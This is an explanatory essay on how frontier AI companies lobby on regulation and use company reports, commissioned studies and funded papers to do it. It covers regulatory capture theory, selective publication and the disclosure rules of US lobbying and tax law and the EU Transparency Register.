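# How Frontier AI Companies Lobby on Regulation and Use Research-Style Publications to Do It

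## What counts as lobbying and what counts as research

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments are still deciding how to regulate them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counts at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current US Congress. The companies lobby on such bills and also publish reports, datasets, working papers and essays on the questions the bills raise, which lawmakers may read as research. The term "research-style publication" covers any document in the form of research that a party with a stake in the policy issued or paid for.

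### Lobbying

Lobbying is the attempt to influence a government decision by communicating with the people who will make it. OECD's *Lobbying in the 21st Century*, from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, treats it as a legitimate way to "influence and inform governments". The informing is real. Officials who regulate a new technology need to know how it works, and many of the people who know best are on the payroll of the companies that build it. Charities and think tanks lobby too. (Legal definitions, which decide who has to register and report, are narrower.)

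The plainest form of lobbying is direct contact, such as a meeting, a phone call or a suggested amendment sent to an aide. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides went to Austin at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were pressing Congress to override state AI rules. The public rarely learns what people say in such meetings. This is one reason Wei, Ezell and colleagues relied on confidential interviews with experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, their 2024 study of industry influence on US policy.

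Public comments and testimony, by contrast, leave a record. A US agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish the proposal, invite written comments from the public, and consider them before it settles the final text, but it doesn't have to follow them. Most agencies post the comments online (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. In testimony, a witness gives a statement to a legislative committee and answers its questions.

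Election spending tries to influence who holds office. In the United States, it usually goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Several AI super PACs were active in the November 2026 midterms. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that these groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

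Companies also run campaigns aimed at the public, through advertising, interviews and opinion pieces. Wei and colleagues class these as indirect influence, along with influence on academics, think tanks and journalists, because they affect policy only if the people they reach go on to sway policymakers.

AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and a research-style publication can be useful in every part of this work. A lobbyist can leave a report behind after a meeting, a company can cite it in a comment, and a campaign can take a number from it for an advertisement.

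### Five kinds of research-style publication

The documents differ in who writes them and who pays.

- In a company data report, a company's own staff measure something and publish the figures, sometimes using models or records that nobody outside the company has. An early example is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues, a paper that OpenAI researchers co-wrote and that estimates how much of people's work language models could affect.
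- In a company policy paper, the company sets out the rules it would like. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a new oversight body and describes how developers would deal with it.
- In an executive's essay, a company's leader argues in his or her own name. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026.
- For a commissioned study, a company pays an outside body to look into a question that matters to the company. Meta, which has released some of its models for anyone to download, commissioned a 2025 report on the economic effects of open source AI from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source software.
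- In a paper by an outside author with company funding, the author works elsewhere but company money supports the author or the author's institution. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, published through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings discloses on the paper that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support it. The authors add that no company paid them for the article.

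None of these labels settles whether a document is research or advocacy. Research and advocacy are the ends of a range, and most of the interesting documents fall between them. Tran and colleagues borrow a related distinction from the study of science policy. An "issue advocate" presents evidence that narrows the choice toward one policy, while an "honest broker" presents evidence that widens the options a decision maker can see.

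Four features help to place a document on the range from research to advocacy. At the research end, authors state a method that others could follow, share enough data for others to check the numbers, and ask a question whose answer could have been unfavorable to the funder. At the advocacy end, there may be little of this, and the main content is a policy request, such as passing a bill, creating an agency, or leaving a practice alone. A document that openly argues for a policy its author wants, such as Google's policy paper, is a position paper. Writing one isn't dishonest, but it causes problems when readers mistake it for something else.

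These features do not always occur together. Vipra and Korinek also make policy requests, after a long economic analysis. They argue that training a leading model costs so much, and running it so little, that the market tends toward monopoly, and that governments may therefore need to regulate the makers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities. At least three of the companies that fund Brookings build large models, yet this conclusion is, on its face, not one they would have asked for. A single case cannot show that donors never affect what a think tank publishes, but it is a good reason not to treat company funding alone as proof that a paper is lobbying.

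It can also be hard to say whether a result goes against the sponsor's interests. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that, once businesses had made complementary investments, language models could affect at least half the tasks of as many as 49 percent of workers. This estimate is good advertising for language models, but it is also an argument for regulating them. Vipra and Korinek use it that way, arguing that policymakers ought to pay close attention when a private company predicts that its own product may disrupt the economy.

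Authors can also use a research paper for advocacy after publishing it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the editors, Carpenter and Moss, discuss a 2002 article by the economist Simeon Djankov and co-authors, which found no visible social benefit from rules that make it hard to start a business. The article did not call for scrapping the rules, but Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that pushed countries to ease them.

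### Who wants what

The companies disagree, so "the AI lobby" is a misleading phrase. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. The table gives its findings on what the developers think should happen before a company releases a powerful model and what they think should happen to state laws.

| Company | Before a release | State laws |
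|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Opposes overriding them unless a federal law at least matches its own proposal |
| OpenAI | An existing federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, becomes the central tester; no stated view on whether it could halt a release | Sees them as a bridge to a national standard |
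| Google | Developers certify themselves to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | No explicit position on overriding them |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models, and the data centres that train them (a 2023 proposal) | Its president has criticised the current patchwork of rules |
| Meta | No review before release; companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | No position in the comparison |

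The state-law column concerns preemption, which is a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Preemption matters so much because the states have moved faster than Congress. Six months after President Trump warned them not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Preemption can come with very little federal regulation or with a lot, and a company that tells a reporter it "supports federal rules" could mean either. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would also override state laws but would place a duty of care on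 AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Investors also try to influence AI regulation. The major funders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the political groups around AI, Gage (2026) summarizes the network's view that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Trade associations such as the Information Technology Industry Council and TechNet, which represent many companies, have generally preferred a single national standard to a set of state ones.

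Nonprofits that favour regulation are on the other side, but at least one of them also takes money from an AI developer. Gage reports that Anthropic is a large donor to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied super PACs back candidates who want binding rules for frontier developers. So the head of another of these nonprofits, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was not quite right to complain to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The independence of groups that campaign for regulation needs checking like anyone else's.

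Some developers, most clearly OpenAI, lobby for certain rules and against others. OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal rules, and it has asked California to toughen a state law that it once fought. Its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, praises building national policy up from the states, which he calls "reverse federalism", while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund super PACs that want to override the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent once one considers who gets to write the rules. That may be right, but Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and companies do sometimes change their minds, so the record could also be explained without a deliberate strategy.

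### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture roughly means that rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition, in which the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They accept that requiring intent will cause people to miss some real cases, but think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. Under either definition, capture excludes bad policies that companies had no part in and good policies that they lobbied for.

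A rule that matches a company's wishes does not prove capture. An industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also benefits the industry. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Even a company's private hopes are weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the end of the new federal railroad commission, because with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that this letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, proves only that one interested man expected them to.

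They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. If Congress created the self-certification body that Google proposes, a critic would have to say what the public needed instead and trace the difference to Google's lobbying. The same test should apply to the agency Anthropic proposes. A company that asks for strict rules could still be seeking capture, because in the classic theory, set out by George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome heavy regulation that keeps newcomers out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that the AI industry would get weak rules or none.

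Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

Whether AI companies have already captured US policy is disputed. Most of the interviewees in Wei and colleagues thought they had not, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, consider capture so broad that the public and policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Part of this disagreement may be due to timing, since the interviews took place in January and February 2024. Part of it probably comes from different views of the public interest. The 17 interviews produced 14 different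 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to staying competitive, and people who rank those goals differently will see capture in different places.

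## Why accurate research can still mislead lawmakers

An industry can steer regulation without telling lawmakers anything false. The main theories of how this happens come from economists, political scientists and legal scholars who were mostly thinking about oil, trucking, farm bills, pollution and alcohol.

### Why industries want rules

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, the 1971 article behind the classic theory of capture, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments, unlike companies, can coerce people, so he asked how an industry would want a government to use that power. A rule that keeps new firms out is often worth more to an industry than cash from the government, because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power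 would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

Voters put up with this because learning about it takes more effort than it is worth to them. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, but each voter's share was small, and the quotas were one policy among hundreds. The refiners had a strong reason to master the subject. This helps explain why an industry's own information can be so influential, because often nobody else has paid to produce any or to check the industry's.

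Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. State weight limits on trucks did follow the interests of farmers and railroads, as he expected. But when he tried to explain why some states licensed occupations earlier than others, more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. A reappraisal published in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

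### Helping friends and flooding agencies

Stigler wrote little about what lobbyists do day to day. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds.

Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on. Lobbyists give their allies policy analysis, news of what other players are planning, and labor. Suppose a lobbyist brings a legislator a good idea for an amendment. The legislator likes it and tells an aide to drop his other work and help the lobbyist develop the details, write a speech and find supporters. She has not changed her mind, but her office is now doing more about this issue and less about others. Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant, because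 it is only useful to an office that puts in work of its own.

On this theory, an entirely accurate report can still shift policy because it makes one side's work easier. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists rarely lie, because being caught by legislators would ruin them. They think the harm is that groups with money get more of a legislator's effort than groups without it, even though no legislator has acted unethically. Public-interest groups can supply the same kind of help, and their reputation for accuracy gives them an edge, but most can afford to provide much less.

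Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds only when a legislator's views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination fairly uncommon, but it may be more common for AI because the subject is new and many legislators have probably not settled their views. Regulators' views can shift too. Engstrom (2013) describes a newer idea, "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to think the way it does.

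Agencies that write detailed rules can also receive too much information. People use the term "information capture" for any influence that comes from supplying or controlling the technical information on which regulators depend. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses it more narrowly, for control over a rule that a party gains through the volume and cost of information. US law requires agencies to consider everything that people submit and sets almost no limit on how much they can submit. A well-funded company can send letters, technical appendices and petitions for years. Groups with less money can't afford to read it all, and they struggle to explain to their donors why an obscure detail matters, so they drop out. The agency's staff then have a lopsided record and face threats to sue that come mostly from one side.

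Every page of that record may be accurate. The process doesn't require corrupt officials, and Wagner argues that it can work even if the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would exclude such cases because it requires intent. Wagner's main examples are pollution rules, while much of the American fight over frontier AI is still about bills, so applying the argument to AI is more a forecast than a finding. Wagner also counts secrecy as a way to raise other people's information costs, and accurate research can mislead most when it is combined with secrecy.

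### Publishing only the good news

Selective publication means releasing favorable findings and withholding unfavorable ones, or never commissioning studies that might produce unfavorable ones. Some AI companies have reportedly withheld research.

Suppose that 50 of 100 products are harmful, and that the companies that make them hold conclusive studies of 30 harmful products and 30 safe ones. The companies publish only the studies that show a product is safe. They say nothing about the other 70 products, of which 50 are harmful. A lawmaker who hears nothing about a product should therefore put the probability of harm at 50/70, or about 71 percent.

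All 30 published studies are correct, but they will still mislead a lawmaker who infers nothing from the absence of published studies on the other 70 products. She will believe that 30 products are safe and give each of the other 70 a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Her average estimate of the chance of harm across all 100 products will therefore be 35 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

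The right answer depends heavily on the probability *q* that a study exists. The probability of harm after silence is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − *q*)), or 1/(2 − *q*).

| Chance that the company holds a study | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

A company's silence can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on *q*, which outsiders usually don't know. An AI developer has usage records and internal test results that nobody else can see. If it has published nothing on whether its customers are cutting jobs, an outsider can't tell whether it found an answer it disliked, is still studying the question, or never looked into it. Suppose a lawmaker thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Her best estimate after silence is 67 percent, which is too high if the company rarely does such research and much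 too low if it nearly always does.

Real studies are seldom conclusive, so lawmakers can be misled by the results a company publishes as well as by its silence about others. Suppose a test gives a favorable result 90 percent of the time for a safe product and 30 percent of the time for a harmful one. If a company ran one test and it was favorable, the probability that the product is harmful should fall from 50 to 25 percent. If the company ran three independent tests and published only one favorable result, the probability should fall only to about 40 percent. If it ran ten, the probability should be about 49 percent, so the published result is almost no evidence of safety. The lawmaker could receive the same document in all three cases.

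### Why silence doesn't give the company away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They showed that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news is pointless because others will infer it from the silence.

Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and each seller knows the quality and can prove it for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller has average quality, 5.5, sellers 6 to 10 will disclose their quality to get a better price. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 3, so sellers 4 and 5 disclose too. The average falls to 2, so seller 3 discloses, and then seller 2 does. Only seller 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this process unraveling.

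The last row of the table is a simple example of the same result. If a study certainly exists, a company's silence proves that the study found harm. Unraveling requires outsiders to know that the company has the evidence, and for research inside AI companies they generally don't. Once silence might mean that nobody looked, outsiders can't tell a company with bad news from one with no news. Unraveling also requires readers who are suspicious enough to think about studies they have never seen, and a congressional aide with an hour to prepare a briefing may not be. Researchers have measured how well readers correct for a sponsor's interest.

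A company can also choose not to test for harm. In a later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom asks whether sellers will test too much or too little when testing and reporting cost them money. A company that expects an unwelcome result has another reason to test too little, and it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm.

### The case for listening to companies anyway

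A lawmaker who responded by ignoring company research would do worse. In the example, she would disregard 30 correct studies and consider 30 safe products as likely to be unsafe as safe. Lawmakers often have no substitute source of information about frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, including telling the public about a model's risks and test results and giving labor market researchers data on how the model is used.

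Rules that lawmakers write without such knowledge can fail to cover what they were meant to cover. Several laws and bills have used thresholds based on a model's characteristics to identify frontier models. Developers then learned to improve an existing model's reasoning with large amounts of additional training. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though these were plainly at the frontier. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that good rules would require scattered local knowledge that no legislature can collect, such as how much risk different people will accept. He would leave most new technology to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. Although he is very worried about capture by large technology companies, he says lawmakers should not shun what industry tells them.

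Hall and Deardorff also argue that legislators can usually tell what a lobby group wants, because its past testimony and reports are public. A lobbyist who wants the same thing as a legislator has no reason to mislead her and good reason to give her the best information available. They add that this argument weakens the more the lobbyist's and legislator's aims differ in the details. Those details matter a lot for AI, because support for "federal rules" can mean many different things.

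Rivals might also publish what a company left out. Competitors, unions and safety groups have reasons to do so, and AI companies disagree with one another about a good deal. This is a real but incomplete check, because rivals can only publish what they know, and competing developers may all prefer to keep quiet about a finding that would hurt the whole industry. If Hall and Deardorff are right that each side mostly lobbies its own allies, contradictory reports may also go to different legislators, and none of them will have to compare the two. In the long technical proceedings that Wagner describes, the poorer side may drop out before the argument about evidence begins.

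### Do safety rules protect the big companies?

Some writers who oppose new AI regulation use the theory of regulatory capture to argue that strict safety rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead the industry.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this argument its usual name. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He explained their fear in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by comparing such regulations to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down the competition. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

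R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. R Street grants that many of the advocates are sincere. The large companies can benefit without conspiring with the advocates.

A rule can plausibly favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed, and a large company can spread it over more sales. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of rules that may be good on balance and still have this effect: the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, after which many smaller banks closed. Vipra and Korinek give the same warning about a suggestion by OpenAI researchers to restrict the use of large amounts of computing power. They say established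 companies could cope with such a restriction more easily, whatever the researchers intended.

The argument describes only some AI companies' behavior, though. If strict rules benefited large developers that much, all of them should be asking for some. Anthropic has proposed a testing agency and Microsoft proposed a licensing plan in 2023, which fits the argument. But Meta opposes any review before release, and OpenAI's president has donated to super PACs that oppose most regulation. R Street says that fierce competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek protection, and it reports that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. This is evidence only of a motive, and the falling prices suggest that regulation had not yet protected any company from competition.

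Who bears the cost also depends on how lawmakers draft the rule. A rule that covers only the largest developers puts the burden on incumbents and spares newcomers. But Ball points out that a fixed threshold that covers only frontier models today will cover smaller firms' models in a few years. He would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models, which would solve at least part of this problem. Politics can even favor small firms. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, by Stigler's own figures, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

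Dickinson's main example doesn't fully support his conclusion. He describes how technology companies lobbied to soften California's 2018 privacy law rather than block it, and how large firms could absorb its costs more easily than small ones. He concludes that lawmakers must choose between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". Yet he also says that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture at most, since the public still benefited overall.

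Less competition might have some safety benefits. Vipra and Korinek argue that companies in a race may skimp on safety research, but also that a few rich companies could build dangerous models sooner. They want governments to keep the market open to new firms and to hold the leading ones to high safety standards.

The theory also applies to deregulation, where *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds that the winning moral arguments can vary a great deal between administrations. A company that wants no rules can benefit from people who sincerely worry about startups or China. Even Leading the Future, which has received money from OpenAI's president, argues that regulation entrenches incumbents.

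R Street's remedy is private governance, in which competing organizations set and enforce standards for AI developers. It expects lax organizations to lose credibility and then business, and it points to credit-rating agencies as a model. The agencies are an awkward choice because, before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and they had been chosen and paid by the issuers of those securities. Ball proposes a version in which the government authorizes and oversees the private bodies, partly to stop them from competing to be the most lenient.

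## Which documents must name their funder

Readers can allow for a sponsor's interest only if they know who the sponsor is. Lobbying laws mostly require people and organizations to report their activities and spending, and rarely require a document to name its funder.

The rules are easier to test on two imaginary documents: a report by a frontier developer's own economists finding that AI has eliminated few jobs, and a paper by a professor with a grant from the same developer that reaches the same conclusion. Readers can see the company's name on the cover of its report, but not whether the company wrote it for a lobbying campaign. They may never learn that the company had any part in the professor's paper.

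### Who has to register in the United States

The main federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, requires lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists to register and then file quarterly reports. Under the act, according to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one "lobbying contact" and who, over three months, spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on "lobbying activities".

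A lobbying contact is a message to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about a matter such as a bill, rule, contract or nomination. Covered officials include members of Congress and their aides, the president, White House staff and senior political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A company's researchers could therefore explain a paper to career engineers at a federal testing body for months without making a lobbying contact.

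A company with its own lobbyists has to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm has to register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Any large developer with a Washington office will easily exceed these thresholds, so the 20 percent test matters more. In one example from the guidance, a law firm has two lawyers working for a client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25 percent but never talks to an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

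By the same reasoning, an economist who writes policy reports all year but never contacts an official is not a lobbyist, and neither is a chief executive who meets senators a few times a year. But if the company has registered because of other employees, it must count the cost of those meetings as a lobbying expense.

### How the act treats research

Several exclusions from "lobbying contact" cover the kinds of document that companies publish:

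- speeches, articles and other material that the company distributes to the public
- testimony to a congressional committee, and statements for the record of a hearing
- written answers to an official who has asked for specific information
- replies to a notice in the Federal Register, where agencies announce proposed rules, and other written comments in a public proceeding

When a company posts a report, an essay or a comment that asks Congress for a particular law, the post is not a lobbying contact. This exclusion is sensible, since without it a newspaper column about a bill might count as lobbying because a senator could read it.

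"Lobbying activities" is a broader term that includes research and other background work "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts". In one of the guidance's examples, a research assistant prepares talking points for a chief executive's meeting with a defense official, and the company must include the cost of that work in its lobbying expenses. A communication that is not itself a contact, such as a public comment, can also be a lobbying activity if it supports a contact.

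Whether work on the jobs report counts as a lobbying expense depends on what the company intended. If it asked its economists for a report that its lobbyists could use against a bill, the economists' time counts. If they wrote it for the public and a lobbyist found a use for it a year later, their time probably doesn't count. If the lobbyist emails the report to a Senate aide with a note about the bill, the note is probably a lobbying contact either way. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because most evidence of the company's intent is in its own files.

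The act is less likely to cover the professor. A research grant does not make her a lobbyist unless the developer also pays her to contact officials. If the developer commissioned her study for its lobbyists to use, it should include the payment in its lobbying expenses, but it doesn't have to name her or the study.

### What a quarterly report leaves out

The U.S. Code requires each quarterly report to list the specific issues on which the company lobbied, with bill numbers where practicable. The report must also list the chambers of Congress and agencies that the company's lobbyists contacted, the lobbyists' names, and any interest that a foreign entity has in the issues. The company gives a single good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, or just ticks a box if the total is under $5,000.

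The act does not require a company to report whether it supported or opposed a bill. Under the guidance, a report should still give more than a bill number, so that the public can tell from the report alone what the specific issue was. The model entry cites a defense spending bill and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". A reader learns which part of the bill interested the client, but not whether the client wanted more or less money for restoration.

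The company also does not have to divide its spending by bill. If it reports $500,000 and lists ten bills, it could have spent nearly all the money on one of them. The lobbying report does not show which officials the lobbyists met or which documents they handed over. The cost of the jobs report, if the company counted it, is included in the same total as salaries, office rent and payments to outside firms.

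Advertising is also omitted. In the guidance's example, a company that wants a new road hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company has to count the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees.

Companies can also calculate their expenses under tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies that report the same total may therefore have done quite different amounts of federal lobbying. Boxes A, B and C on the form show which method a company used, so readers can check whether two companies used the same one before comparing them.

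When a coalition hires lobbyists, their client is the coalition, not its members. The registration must name an outside organization only if it gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Even then, the coalition can instead point to a public list of members on its website, unless the member plans, supervises or controls a substantial part of the lobbying, generally at least 20 percent. In one of the guidance's examples, ten organizations each give $50,000 to a coalition, which has to disclose the one that sends a vice president to help direct its strategy. In another, a member of an association pays $30,000 a month toward lobbying, but it isn't an active participant because it only passes on its list of priorities and answers occasional questions. A company can therefore pay a lot and stay off the registration if it lets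 others do the planning, although if it is registered itself, it must include its lobbying dues in its own total.

The congressional officials who receive the reports can ask about errors but cannot enforce the act, which is the responsibility of the U.S. attorney's office in Washington.

### Research and lobbying in tax law

American tax law has a more detailed test of what counts as research. The test exists because a charity that lobbies too much can face penalty taxes or lose its tax exemption, so charities need to know which of their publications count as lobbying. Most frontier developers are not charities, but many of the think tanks and universities they fund are.

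A charity's paper counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the federal regulation for charities that choose a fixed spending limit, includes the example of a group that writes a paper on a state's environmental problems and gives it to a legislator. The paper takes no view on any bill, so it isn't lobbying. A study of AI and jobs that never mentions a bill wouldn't be lobbying either, even if a legislator read it as an argument against one.

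A paper that takes a view can still qualify for an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". The regulation defines this as an independent and objective exposition of a subject. The paper may argue for a position if it contains "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusions. Unsupported opinion does not qualify. The IRS, the federal tax agency, describes the same exception for private foundations.

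The regulation illustrates the test mainly with examples about pesticides. One group collects information to show that pesticides are dangerous and supports bills to ban them, without fairly presenting the other side. Its project fails the test. A second group analyzes the costs and benefits of using pesticides, controlling them and developing alternatives, then concludes that legislators should act promptly. Its report passes even though it takes a position, because it isn't one-sided. A "fact sheet" by a third group's consultant fails because it includes the experiments that support its argument and omits those that tend to dispute it.

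In one example, which closely resembles the case of the imaginary professor, an organization gives a university professor a grant for a study and a book on pesticides and crop yields. The organization takes no position and does not control what the professor writes. The book concludes that pesticides often help and argues against pending bills to ban them. The book passes because it also describes the disadvantages of pesticides and does not tell readers to contact legislators. Nothing in the example requires the book to name its funder.

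A charity can't use the exception if it aims its distribution only at people interested in one side. A group also loses the exception if, for example, it broadcasts a program favoring restrictions at 8:00 on a Thursday evening and the opposing program at 7:00 on a Sunday morning. A study may name the undecided senators on a committee, but it loses the exception if it adds that readers should write to them.

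Later use can also change how the law treats a document. Suppose a group gives a one-sided report on a bill to 50 people, and two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The cost of the report then normally counts as lobbying of the public. But the rule applies only to money the group spent in the six months before the mailing, so a group can avoid it by waiting long enough. The rule never makes a report count as direct lobbying, so a charity can go on giving a fair report to legislators.

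This is a better test than anything in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because it depends on what the document contains. But it normally applies to one publication at a time, so it offers little protection against selective publication. Groups on every side of a debate can also plan their publications to meet it. The Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, a fact sheet for nonprofits, recommends that they use the exception carefully to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

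*Influencing legislation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a separate rule for businesses. Research counts as influencing legislation if a company does it to support a lobbying communication, even one it has not yet made. The company then can't deduct the cost of the research from its taxable income. Corporate tax returns are confidential, so the public learns nothing from this.

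### The European Union, Britain and California

The European Union's rules cover research more directly. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) set up the current Transparency Register, which covers activities including preparing or commissioning position papers and "commissioning and carrying out research", if the objective is to influence EU policy, law or decisions. Unlike in the United States, research counts whether or not a lobbyist plans to use it in a meeting. If the developer meant its jobs report to influence an EU law, the cost belongs in its register entry. The register also covers contributions to consultations and hearings, which American law leaves out of "lobbying contact", but not replies to an EU institution's direct request for facts, data or expertise.

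A company in the register names the EU proposals it is trying to influence and estimates its annual costs within a bracket, the highest being €10 million or more. Clients also name the intermediaries they pay to advance their interests and give a cost bracket for each. But the register has no list of studies, and no rule requires a study to print its sponsor's name. A consultancy that writes research to advance a developer's interests should appear as an intermediary, but it is less clear whether a professor who has a grant and writes what she likes should too.

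Think tanks and other registrants without commercial interests have to name a contributor only if it gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of their budget. A think tank with a budget of €4 million could therefore take €350,000 from a frontier developer without naming it.

EU institutions make registration a condition of some kinds of access, and the register's staff can remove organizations that break its code of conduct and ban them for up to two years. However, the European Court of Auditors found weak enforcement and missing data, according to *Lobbying review* by the British anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption. The group still considers the register a useful model.

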